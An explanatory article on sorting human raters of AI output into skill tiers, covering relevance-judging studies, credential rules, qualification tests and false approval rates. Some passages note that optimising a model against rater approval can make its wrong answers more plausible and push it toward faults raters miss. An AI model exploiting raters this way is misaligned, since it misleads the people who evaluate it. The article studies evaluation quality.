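# How raters of AI output are sorted into novice, intermediate and expert tiers

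## What a rater tier is and what it is for

A rater is a person who judges the output of an AI system by approving or rejecting it, scoring it, or ranking it against another output. Raters include crowd workers who do small paid tasks on an online marketplace, staff of labelling companies, professionals such as doctors and programmers who rate answers in their own field, and researchers at AI developers. They differ a good deal in how well they can tell a right answer from one that only looks right, so the people who run evaluations often sort them into tiers. A tier is a class of raters (usually novice, intermediate or expert) with a stated rule for who belongs in it.

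Developers use ratings to compare and train models. To compare two models, they show raters an answer from each to the same question, and the model whose answers raters prefer more often ranks higher. To train a model, they can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters choose the better of two outputs many thousands of times. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it predicts which output a rater would prefer. The developer then adjusts the original model until its outputs score highly with the reward model. Only the raters can check whether the preferred answer is right in this procedure.

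### Approval and correctness

Approval is a rater's verdict that an output is good or correct. Correctness is whether the output is right, which someone has to establish independently of that rater, for instance by running the code or checking the proof. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that a rater approves. For example, a rater who approves 8 of 20 wrong outputs has a false approval rate of 40%.

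If the same rater approves all 80 right outputs, the rater's overall accuracy is 92%. A colleague who rejects every wrong output and 8 right ones is also 92% accurate, but has a false approval rate of zero. An evaluator who wants to catch errors needs the colleague, but can't tell the two raters apart by accuracy alone.

The false approval rate also explains why evaluators split raters by skill. Let *c* be the share of outputs that are right, *t* the share of right outputs that a rater approves, and *f* the false approval rate. The rater then approves a share *ct* + (1 − *c*)*f* of all outputs. With *c* = 0.8 and *t* = 1, a novice whose *f* is 0.4 approves 88% of the outputs, and an expert whose *f* is 0.1 approves 82%. Suppose a new version of the model is wrong just as often but more plausibly, as can happen when a developer trains on raters' approval. If the novice's *f* rises to 0.7 and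 the expert's to 0.15, the novice approves 94% and the expert 83%. An evaluator who pools the two raters sees average approval rise from 85% to 88.5% and may take it for progress, although the share of right outputs is still 80%. Keeping the raters separate shows that the gap between them has grown from 6 points to 11.

An evaluator with an answer key (the set of answers treated as correct when scoring raters) could compute the false approval rate directly. Often no key exists for the items that matter most, and a widening gap between tiers is then one of the few available warnings of false approvals. But the gap can also widen because experts are fussier about style or reject more correct answers, and it means little unless top-tier raters really are more accurate.

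Researchers who study search engines have long compared judges of different skill. In *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2012) compared two search engines for the UK's National Archives over 48 queries. The judges were 73 crowd workers, paid four US cents per list of ten results, and one expert, a history graduate who had headed search at the Archives for about three years. On a five-point satisfaction scale, the expert gave the better engine 3.90 and the poorer one 2.60, while the crowd gave them 4.18 and 4.08. The expert judged 51% of the poorer engine's top ten results relevant, and the crowd judged 63% relevant. For the better engine, the figures were 81% for the expert and 77% for the crowd, so the crowd was more lenient about relevance only on the poorer engine. The workers' confidence ratings did not reveal the problem,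 since they averaged 4.12 out of 5, close to the expert's 4.25.

Both sets of judgments still put the same engine first. The crowd's judgments would have been enough to choose between these engines, and they cost $43, compared with $106 for the expert's. Clough and colleagues doubted that crowd judgments would be enough to choose between two good engines. One expert is a weak standard, though, and a second might have preferred the lower-ranked engine.

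### Gold, silver and bronze judges

That comparison followed the pattern of an earlier one with three tiers, reported in *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008). It used material from TREC, an annual exercise in which research groups run their search systems on shared documents and queries. The documents were about 370,000 public web pages of CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation. The task was based on one that CSIRO's science communicators, who write such pages, do in their work, which is to find the key pages for a new overview of a topic. "Gold" judges were communicators who had written the search topic themselves. "Silver" judges were communicators who knew the task but had not written the topic. "Bronze" judges were researchers taking part in TREC who neither knew the task nor had written the topic. The bronze judges made the original judgments, and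 gold or silver judges later re-judged a sample of the same pages for 33 of the 50 topics.

Agreement between the three groups was low. Bailey and colleagues then asked whether this mattered, since a ranking of systems can stay much the same even when judges disagree about many single pages. They found small but consistent differences in both the systems' scores and their order. The usual measure of how well two orders match is Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) quotes the results. Replacing gold judges with silver gave a tau of 0.96 or 0.94, depending on how one scores a system, and replacing gold with bronze gave 0.73 or 0.66. Ignoring ties, silver judges reversed the order of two or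 three in every hundred pairs of systems, and bronze judges reversed about 14 to 17.

Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges "may not be able to substitute for topic and task experts". *Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008), a version of the same paper with a milder abstract, accepts them as possible substitutes "with some caution". The researchers used the stricter wording again elsewhere, and the rank correlations seem to support it. Knowing the task apparently mattered more than having written the topic. Silver judges, who knew the task but had not written the topics, disagreed with the topic writers about many pages but still ranked the systems almost identically.

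If so, it might help to tell bronze judges what the insiders know. The next year CSIRO could spare nobody to judge. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* (Balog, Thomas and colleagues, 2008) describes giving the participants, who judged instead, the reply that CSIRO's enquiries desk had sent to each question. Rankings from different participants' judgments then correlated at 0.92. This somewhat overstates the agreement between judges, because 24 of the 67 topics with judgments had a single judge, whose labels went into every ranking. There were also no gold judgments that year to compare against, so the bronze judges could have agreed with one another and still been wrong.

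Palotti and colleagues compared raters of medical web pages, using paid medical students as the standard. Unpaid medical students re-judged pages in class, under strict time limits and without training, while laypeople did so with training and no time limit. The unpaid students tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the query, although the task was to decide whether it fitted the case behind the query and supported the right diagnosis. On average, they gave higher relevance scores than each of the five paid students, and the laypeople showed a similar trend. This is a fairly clear example of how approval can differ from correctness, since a page can match every word of a query and point to the wrong disease. It also makes tiers harder to define, because the paid and unpaid students had broadly the same schooling but differed in pay, training and time.

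### When the gold judges were wrong

*On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold–bronze comparison with its seven authors as the gold judges. They wrote 50 web-search topics and made 10,333 judgments of pages for NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC. Two groups of bronze judges, five hourly-paid students at Waseda University and five professional labellers from a Chinese company, judged the same pages. The authors marked 31% of the pages relevant, the professionals 36% and the students 46%.

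Both groups are bronze under the 2008 rule, but the professionals spent about 41 seconds on a page and the students 21 (Sakai and colleagues took 26). The professionals' ranking of the search systems was also closer to the gold ranking than to the students'. The difference within the bronze tier was therefore at least as large as the difference between bronze and gold. Sakai and colleagues suspect that motivation and experience explain it, since the professionals had a reputation to maintain with their employer.

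The authors then reconsidered 218 pages that they had marked irrelevant but both bronze judges had marked relevant, with at least one judge marking them highly relevant. They conceded that 102 of these pages (46.8%) were relevant. A typical note read "I don't know why I missed this". The concession rate is probably somewhat high, because the authors knew that bronze judges had approved every page on the list and had only about ten pages per topic to review, compared with about two hundred in the first round. The rate also varied widely between authors. One conceded 2 of 15 pages, and another conceded 27 of 34.

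Even when discounted, the result affects how one should read a false approval rate. On the 25 topics, the gold judges had originally marked 3,537 pages irrelevant, and both bronze judges approved 439 of them (12.4%). Removing the 102 conceded pages lowers the figure to 337 of 3,435 (9.8%). Nearly a quarter of the apparent false approvals were errors in the gold judges' labels, even though the authors had re-examined only half of the 439.

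The person who wrote a query has special authority over what is relevant to it, but nobody has that authority over correctness, such as whether a proof is valid or a dose is safe. This makes the finding more worrying for AI evaluation. If gold judges make mistakes even when their own view defines the answer, there is little reason to expect experts to make fewer when it does not.

Lower-tier raters are sometimes stricter than higher-tier ones. Sakai and colleagues cite Eero Sormunen's 2002 re-judging of 38 TREC topics, in which the original gold judges were more lenient, accepting many pages that the bronze judges thought only marginally relevant.

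### How much the choice of judges matters

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had eight academics who work on search re-judge a widely used TREC collection from 2019. Their agreement with the original judges on its four-grade scale was not far above chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.19, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall ranking of the systems hardly changed, although some systems that use large language models dropped. The table lists this result with the other comparisons. The ranges reflect different ways of scoring a system or combining judges, and the studies used different systems and topics, so only large differences mean much.

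| Study | Judges compared | Rank correlation (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | gold and silver | 0.94–0.96 |
| Bailey and colleagues | gold and bronze | 0.66–0.73 |
| Palotti and colleagues | paid and unpaid medical students | 0.64–0.81 |
| Palotti and colleagues | paid medical students and laypeople | 0.67–0.75 |
| Sakai and colleagues | gold and professional bronze | 0.52–0.80 |
| Sakai and colleagues | gold and student bronze | 0.25–0.49 |
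| Parry and colleagues | original judges and academics | 0.88–0.90 |

Raters can have low agreement and still produce a stable ranking of systems, because random disagreement largely cancels out when averaged over many queries. Leniency towards one kind of fault does not cancel out, so it raises the ranking of whichever system has that fault. Palotti and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ben Carterette and Ian Soboroff deliberately put systematic errors into a set of judgments and found large effects on the ranking. RLHF carries a further risk, because optimising a model against the judgments will tend to push it towards whatever faults the raters let through.

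### Five ways of assigning a tier

Whether a rater is gold, silver or bronze depends on whether they wrote the topic and whether they do the job it concerns, both of which are easy to establish. Raters of AI output seldom write the questions, and the job may be anything from tax law to topology, so evaluators use other rules to assign tiers.

People who sort raters into tiers can go by credentials, such as a degree, licence, job title or length of experience that a person offers as evidence of skill. They can give a scored qualification test before the work starts. They can mix calibration items, which have known answers, into the real work and see how the rater does on them (many people call these "gold questions", which are unrelated to gold judges). They can use a track record, which is the rater's measured accuracy over many past judgments whose right answers later became known. Or they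 can look at how often a rater agrees with other raters, on the assumption that skilled people tend to converge. Every rule that produces a number also needs a cut score to separate one tier from the next.

The meaning of "novice" and "expert" depends on the rule used to sort raters, so two evaluations that both report expert approval may have asked quite different people. Under a credential rule, a cardiologist with no track record is an expert on the first day of rating, while someone without a degree who has caught faulty medical answers for two years is a novice. Under a track-record rule, that novice could be the best rater in the pool. Under an agreement rule, "expert" means close to the consensus, so a rater who is right when most of the others are wrong falls into the bottom tier.

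## The case for credentials

Of these five rules, only the credential rule can place a rater who has not yet answered any questions. A qualification test needs questions with trusted answers, a track record takes months to build, and agreement needs other raters who have judged the same items. A degree or licence already exists when the rater applies. It took years of examinations and supervised work, which somebody else paid for, and an evaluator can read it in a few minutes.

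AI developers pay for credentialed raters on a large scale. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. One reason is that most professional work has no automatic test. A computer can check whether code runs, but there is no comparable check for a financial analysis or an advertisement, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"). Without an answer key, an evaluator has nothing to score raters against, so credentials are one of the few kinds of evidence left.

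### What a short test cannot cover

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark shows why a career might be better evidence of expertise than a quiz. Its 1,320 tasks are based on real work from 44 occupations, and each takes a professional about seven hours on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, graded models on 220 of these tasks. They gave people from the relevant occupation a request, up to 17 reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so a qualification test of twenty would take a candidate more than twenty hours and still cover only a fraction of the job. To write the tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupations.

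These professionals also had to show a history of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Management experience is relevant because managers spend much of their time judging other people's work, which is close to what a rater does.

Credentials are also easy for outsiders to interpret. The former employers of the GDPval professionals include Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Department of Defense. A hospital director who hears that physicians approved a model's advice knows roughly how much weight to give their approval. If the raters had instead qualified by scoring 85% on a developer's own quiz, the director would need to see the quiz to judge what their approval meant.

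Some evidence also suggests that having the right job makes someone a better judge. In the CSIRO comparison, the silver judges, who were science communicators, came much closer to the gold ranking than the bronze judges, who were search researchers. The bronze judges were presumably no less educated, so the difference seems to come from the judges' jobs rather than their schooling.

### How evaluators write the rule

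Who counts as an expert varies widely. GDPval and *Xpertbench* (2026), both benchmarks of professional tasks, go by years of practice. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research on language models, goes by academic standing. MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, sorts its raters by academic degree. *ResponseRank* (2025), which reuses MultiPref, describes 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts and two ordinary crowd workers.

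For POLLUX, a benchmark of Russian-language answers, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) required raters to have education, professional practice and experience with language models, as described in *Eye of Judgement*. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the least demanding rule in *RAVEL*. They hired 36 "experts in writing" to score texts by language models and used the scores to check an automatic judge.

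| Source | What the raters judge | Minimum for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | finished professional work | four years in the occupation and a strong CV |
| *Xpertbench* | professional tasks | three years of practice |
| *LMR-BENCH* | research code | two of three: a PhD or several publications; two recent first-author papers at top venues; reviewing for such venues or similar standing |
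| Martynov and colleagues | answers in Russian | relevant education, professional practice and use of language models |
| *ResponseRank*, on MultiPref | pairs of chatbot answers | a graduate degree in the relevant field |
| Feng and colleagues | stories, essays and other writing | a bachelor's degree |

A student taking a master's in literature would count as an expert for Feng and colleagues. Of their 36 raters, 23 were still studying for a master's or a doctorate, and 7 came from engineering subjects. In MultiPref, the same student would be an ordinary worker until graduation. Someone with a new doctorate in chemistry would be an expert in MultiPref but would need four years in a job to qualify for GDPval. An accountant with twenty years of practice and no degree would be in MultiPref's lower tier but could qualify for later rounds of GDPval. OpenAI's recruiting form for those rounds, *Contribute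 to real-world knowledge work*, requires five years in a knowledge-work job and is open to people of different educational levels.

Even for a single dataset, MultiPref, the descriptions in two papers don't settle what "expert" meant. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which also analyses MultiPref, describes a looser criterion than the one in the table. According to that paper, the dataset's makers recorded whether workers had a bachelor's or a graduate degree and used this to determine their expertise. The two papers also give different numbers of annotators, 227 in one and 189 in the other.

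The *LMR-BENCH* rule is easier to meet than "two of three" suggests, though it looks the strictest. A researcher with two recent first-author papers at top conferences (the second condition) nearly always has "several publications" (the first) too. In effect, the rule admits any active researcher, with or without a PhD, which is probably sensible for judging research code.

Martynov and colleagues seem to have applied their education requirement flexibly. The profiles published for their panel on editing and general language include one person with vocational training and another who had not finished a degree. This need not be a fault, since an experienced proofreader may catch more mistakes than a literature graduate. But it means readers can't tell from the stated rule who did the rating.

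Pay for expert raters varies as widely as the meaning of "expert". Martynov and colleagues paid an average of $10.73 an hour in Russia, about a fourteenth of the top rate that Bianet mentions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which a labelling company set raters' pay by education level and country, at between $28 and $90 an hour. The 3,603 raters ranked answers by their own preferences and values, so no ranking could be wrong, and higher pay could not have made the rankings more accurate.

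### Credentials as a first filter

Most of these projects require more than a credential. The GDPval professionals also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Candidates for Xpertbench took an exam in their field and did a trial annotation under the same instructions as the real work. Candidates for POLLUX had to match enough reference answers.

I think credentials are still useful when raters also have to take a test, because they make the test more informative. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten members of the public can reliably spot wrong answers in some field, compared with six in ten licence-holders. Both groups take the same short test, which passes 90% of the people who can and 20% of those who can't. Out of 1,000 members of the public, 90 capable people and 180 others pass, so only a third of those admitted are capable. Out of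 1,000 licence-holders, 540 capable people and 80 others pass, so 87% of those admitted are capable. This advantage disappears if licence-holders judge no better than anyone else.

### Validation by contrast

An evaluator can test whether specialists judge better by giving them and capable outsiders the same items and comparing their accuracy. The case for an expert tier is strong if the outsiders approve many wrong answers that specialists reject. If the outsiders do nearly as well, the items don't require expertise, and the evaluator can save money.

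A comparison of experts and non-experts is only fair if both groups work under the same conditions. *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022) is a good model, although it did not study AI output. It compared how experts and non-experts ranked phrases by difficulty for language learners. Three of the experts knew the CEFR, the European scale of language levels, from their work. They ranked phrases in the same online system as everyone else before receiving a spreadsheet in which to assign a level to each phrase directly, so the spreadsheet task could not influence their rankings.

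The comparison also needs correct answers that do not come from the specialists. If their own judgments define what is correct, they come out ahead by definition. MultiPref suits this comparison in one respect, since two experts and two ordinary workers judge every pair, but their judgments are preferences, which can show that the tiers disagree but not which tier is right.

For chatbot answers, the closest thing to such a contrast is in *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026). Cecil and Freedman split answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases into short sections. A first group of medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked the sections for factual errors. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections that showed some sign of an error. In 70.3% of the comparisons between a first-group annotator and an expert, only the expert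 saw an error, while in 2.6% only the annotator did. If the experts were right, the first group had approved about 83% of the faulty sections.

That figure is much too high as an estimate of what medical expertise adds. More than half of the 834 sections were in the pool because the first group had found nothing wrong with them. In 389, only an AI judge (GPT-5) had reported an error, and in another 35 everybody had missed an error that the researchers had tried to induce with a misleading question. Any error an expert found in these sections counted as a miss for the first group. The experts also read the comments of earlier annotators and the AI judge before they finished, so they knew where to look. And the first group included medical professionals, so the comparison was not strictly between specialists and outsiders.

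Cecil and Freedman also gave the sections to a third group, fact-checkers recruited for their skill in checking claims against published sources. The fact-checkers found an error that a first-pass annotator had missed in 63.6% of comparisons, close to the medical experts' 70.3%. The medical experts saw errors in 84% of the sections, the fact-checkers in 75% and the first-pass annotators in 17%. Most of the gap between the first-pass annotators and the medical experts therefore seems to come from a second look with objections already available. Medical training may explain some of the remaining nine points, but the experts could also have been wrong about some of those sections.

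The experts were not a reliable standard either. Two of them judged the same section in 114 cases and agreed in 81%, barely more than chance. They called nearly nine in ten sections faulty, and two people who did so at random would agree about 80% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level, was 0.05. It might have been higher on a pool with more sound sections. Cecil and Freedman treat their adjudicators as one more perspective rather than the final word, which seems right.

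Strict entry rules do not guarantee agreement in other fields. The GDPval graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The students and graduates who rated for Feng and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, which is stronger than 71% raw agreement because kappa corrects for chance. But they had training and a detailed scoring guide, and the texts they rated were much simpler to judge than professional work with a folder of reference files, so the difference is little evidence about credentials. Their result does suggest that raters admitted under loose entry rules can rate consistently when the instructions are good.

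### How evaluators check a credential

How much a credential proves depends on how it is checked. The simplest check is to read a document, such as a CV, a certificate or an online profile. On its form, OpenAI asks applicants for a LinkedIn profile or else an academic or personal website, and tells them that its partners may contact them to verify their qualifications. Applicants write such profiles themselves, so a certificate is better evidence, but it could still be forged or belong to someone else.

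For some professions, an evaluator can look the applicant up in a licence register, the regulator's list of people who may practise. A register entry is harder to fake than a scanned certificate, and an up-to-date register also shows whether the licence is still valid. But programmers, editors and mathematicians have no such register. A match proves only that someone of that name holds a licence, and doesn't show how well that person practises.

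An interview can show whether applicants know their field and can talk about it sensibly. 凤凰网 reports that Mercor's AI interviewer asked a former journalist and content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, specific questions about her CV. The offer came weeks later and required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her first project, writing model answers, ended within days. In the next, she rated chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. Her CV was good evidence that she could write, but weaker evidence that she could judge a chatbot's help for language learners. The same problem of matching raters to topics comes up whenever a platform moves people between projects.

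Some evaluators let others check raters' qualifications. Cecil and Freedman recruited their medical experts through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, and relied on its certification of their expertise. *Xpertbench* recruited partly through labelling companies and partly through referrals from colleagues. A colleague has seen the candidate work, which is better evidence than any document, but people also refer candidates out of friendship.

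Careful checks leave fewer qualified raters, which affects the evaluation. Martynov and colleagues had only enough experts to put two on each specialist criterion, while five people judged whether an answer was too broken to assess. The two experts disagreed in about 15,300 cases, 9.6% of the final dataset, and there was no third expert to decide. The experts on programming, science problems and factual questions were available so briefly that they rated three models instead of seven.

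None of these checks tests whether someone can judge the output of a language model, a newer skill than any that a degree certifies. Early in the POLLUX project, experts read answers from 20 models to the same 36 prompts. The answers seemed creative at first, but as the experts read more, they noticed that nearly all the models used the same stock plots and phrases. For example, a tense conversation between lovers kept coming with rain outside the window and whitened knuckles. The experts' literary education had not prepared them for this, because readers notice the repetition only when they compare answers. Martynov and colleagues then showed a selection of these texts to all their annotators before the rating began.

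## The case for qualification tests

A qualification test is the most direct way to find out whether someone can judge a language model's output. Before the work begins, candidates judge some sample output and their verdicts are scored. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, point out that software can mark such tests. They cite experiments by Heer and Bostock on how people read charts, in which qualification tests screened out unprepared workers and improved the results.

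A qualification test can screen out many candidates who meet a degree requirement. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes how researchers recruited raters for a model that backs its answers with quotations. They accepted only people in the UK with English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree. A hundred of these people rated the same 20 comparisons. To pass, they had to agree with the researchers 85% of the time on whether an answer was plausible, whether the quotation supported it and which answer was better overall. Only 24 passed. After three more rounds, the researchers had a pool of 113 "super raters".

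Tests can also admit people whom a credential rule would turn away, such as an accountant with twenty years of practice and no degree. Evaluators often lose this advantage by requiring a degree first, as those researchers did. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) has no such requirement. Its raters judge videos that explain research papers, and they qualify by answering ten questions on the background to each paper, whatever their education. Someone can therefore qualify for one paper and fail for another. The questions test whether a candidate could follow the video, which is not quite the same as being able to judge it. But they take only minutes, so a similar test could be practical for work like GDPval's, where a single comparison takes an hour.

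### The InstructGPT screening

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. Customers' requests to the model could touch on sensitive subjects, so OpenAI wanted raters who would notice harmful output and who understood what different groups might object to.

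Candidates first flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and model outputs, some of which were toxic, sexual, violent or political, and the researchers compared these flags with their own. Next, candidates ranked several outputs for the same customer prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings. Candidates then wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used this question to help build a team whose members together covered many groups.

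The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The self-assessment had no pass mark, so the researchers made the final choice by judgment, using anonymised results.

Whether 75% is demanding depends on how well the researchers agreed with one another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports agreement rates from an earlier OpenAI project, in which researchers chose the better of two summaries. They agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, where guessing would give 50%. If InstructGPT's rankings were about as difficult, candidates had to match the researchers roughly as well as the researchers matched one another. A much higher cut score would have favored candidates who were lucky or who shared one particular researcher's tastes. Agreement on the summary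 project rose to about 95% when the researchers had discussed a pair with each other, so discussing the items first is probably a good way to write an answer key.

Three of the four parts of OpenAI's screening were about sensitive content, and none directly tested whether a candidate could spot a false statement. This suited OpenAI's aim, but in the final evaluations the raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Passing this screening is better evidence of a rater's sensitivity than of their skill at catching errors.

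Ouyang and colleagues also hired a comparison group from the same suppliers without screening. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and the screened raters 72.6%. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. Screening made no visible difference to this main result, although it may have improved the flagging of harmful text, which neither comparison measures. Leaving out the raters who agreed less with the researchers did not help in the summary project either.

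### Four tests for Llama 2

Meta set harder limits a year later. According to *Llama 2* (2023), candidates had to pass four tests:

- A 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90% for the opening part and an average score of 4 for the rest.
- A test of 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the written examples.
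- A test of 31 questions in which candidates graded and ranked answers. Meta collected its own team members' responses beforehand, and candidates passed if they agreed on more than 26.
- A writing test in which candidates answered at least 6 of 18 prompts and needed an average above 4.

Anyone can reapply fixed pass marks like these and get the same result, which is not true of OpenAI's soft cutoffs. But requiring candidates to pass every test also excludes some capable people. If capable candidates have a 90% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent, about a third of them will fail at least one. Under OpenAI's approach, the researchers could still accept someone who narrowly missed one mark and did very well on the rest.

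Much of Meta's process tests writing because the company also needed people to write model answers. A rater who only approves or ranks outputs does not need to write well. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, notes that it is unclear whether the people who supplied Meta's preference ratings took these tests. The phrase "our different data collection tasks" in Meta's paper suggests that they did. The survey found nothing about this in Meta's follow-up work.

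### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Research groups still publish their tests. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dilemmas between values, has one of the most demanding. Candidates need a master's degree, 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory exam, and a kappa above 0.75 with the answer key on 50 practice items. After training, they take another 50-item exam with the same cut score. A kappa of 0.75 is more agreement than Feng and colleagues' trained writing raters reached with one another (0.71). Agreement with an answer key is also an odd standard for dilemmas, because someone who reasons well from different values will fail.

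Martynov and colleagues set a lower bar for the POLLUX raters, a match of 0.7 with the reference answers. When a candidate's score differed from the reference, the supervisor for that field read the candidate's comments to judge how large the disagreement really was. This takes more work than automatic marking, but it gives candidates some protection against errors in the reference answers.

For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, candidates rated answers for factual correctness, safety, fairness and language. They also corrected flawed answers, which is a useful test because it requires finding the errors first. Only candidates who agreed closely enough with expert labels went on to live work. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a pilot study that picked three raters partly for self-consistency. Checking self-consistency doesn't require an answer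 key, but it can miss raters who are consistently wrong.

### From 200 workers to 12

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) shows that problem most clearly. The researchers wanted workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge machine-written summaries. They accepted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Two hundred of these workers took the qualification test, in four rounds of 50.

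Each candidate studied definitions and worked examples, then restated the instructions in their own words. They then read three articles, each with one summary, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary. The questions covered whether it was understandable, free of repetition, grammatical, coherent, faithful to the article and focused on the most important points. Zhang and colleagues compared these 18 answers with their own. The last article also contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

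The researchers sorted the candidates into four tiers, whose names have nothing to do with the gold, silver and bronze judges of web pages:

| Tier | Rule | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| GOLD | passed the attention check, no mistakes | 8 |
| SILVER | passed the attention check, one mistake | 18 |
| BRONZE | passed the attention check, more than one mistake | 112 |
| BLOCK | failed the attention check | 62 |

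Nearly a third of the candidates failed the attention check, even though earlier employers had approved at least 99% of their work. Approval rates on the platform are evidently a poor predictor of whether someone reads the instructions.

The 26 GOLD and SILVER workers could go on to an endurance task, which took about an hour. They scored four summaries of each of ten articles from 1 to 10 on how well they captured the important points. Seven workers never started, seven gave up partway and 12 finished. Everyone who finished passed, whatever scores they gave.

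The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers found. The test alone cost $1.40 per candidate, including Amazon's fee. These costs were low partly because candidates received only $1 for roughly half an hour. At $15 an hour for both stages, the cost would be about $214 per worker found, which is still modest if the worker then judges thousands of outputs.

The 12 workers agreed with one another more than three expert researchers did on the same endurance task, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 compared with 0.20. The workers' alpha would have been 0.45 without one person, who usually submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article at 130 words a minute. That pace is slow, so this worker may sometimes have just been reading fast. But if the worker was skimming, then someone who skims had got through the attention check, 17 of the 18 questions and the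 endurance task.

Zhang and colleagues then set a new task, in which workers compared machine-written summaries with a reference summary and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the information in each also appeared in the other. Eight of the 12 finished it and reached an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had not taken the test. The test clearly succeeded in finding people who rate consistently.

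### Consistency without correctness

The researchers asked experts to answer a random sample of 50 questions from this last task. The rank correlation between the workers' scores and the experts' was 0.03, or almost no relation. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.61 to 0.65 and say it is too wide to support any conclusion. They may be too cautious, because the usual formula for 50 independent answers gives an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31, which would at least rule out a close match.

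The experts' alpha was 0.52, almost the same as the workers'. Raters within each group agreed with one another fairly well, but the two groups scored differently. In one case, the reference summary was about a chief executive who avoids the press, and the machine wrote "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight". The experts gave this 1 out of 5 for how much of its content appeared in the reference. The workers gave it 5, which is hard to defend on any reading of the question.

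A test can therefore select for consistency without ensuring correctness. People who read instructions carefully and apply them the same way will pass, and they will keep agreeing with one another even when they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correctness check to the endurance stage.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes a later use of the same two-stage design. After a tutorial, 230 candidates marked the errors in five machine-written texts, and the 50 whose F1 score against the answer key was above 0.5 passed. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a candidate finds most of the errors in the key and marks little else. The cutoff was stricter than it sounds, because the seven researchers averaged only 0.44 when compared with one another. The researchers later checked 108 of the errors that these workers had marked in the real texts and judged 49 of them (45%) correct.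 Another 17 had the wrong label, usually because the worker had found a real error but misnamed it, and 31 were simply wrong. Passing the test therefore didn't guarantee accurate work, though the test may still have helped, since there was no unscreened group for comparison.

Better design could prevent some of these failures. Many tests score overall agreement, which hides false approvals. If 16 of 20 test items are right, a candidate who approves everything scores 80%, the pass mark on Meta's 42-question test. If ten are right and ten are wrong, the same candidate scores 50%. Reporting the false approval rate separately also helps.

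The answer key matters even more. All of these tests compared candidates' answers with those of researchers or experts, so they favoured people who made the same mistakes. Where possible, an evaluator should use items whose answers do not depend on opinion, such as code that fails when it runs or a quotation that is missing from its source.

### Easy tests and hard tests

Testing people on the same task they will do in the real work may also help. Zhang and colleagues tested people on yes-or-no questions but later asked them to score the overlap between summaries, which may partly explain the poor match with experts. But Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* that a test's difficulty can matter more than its similarity to the job.

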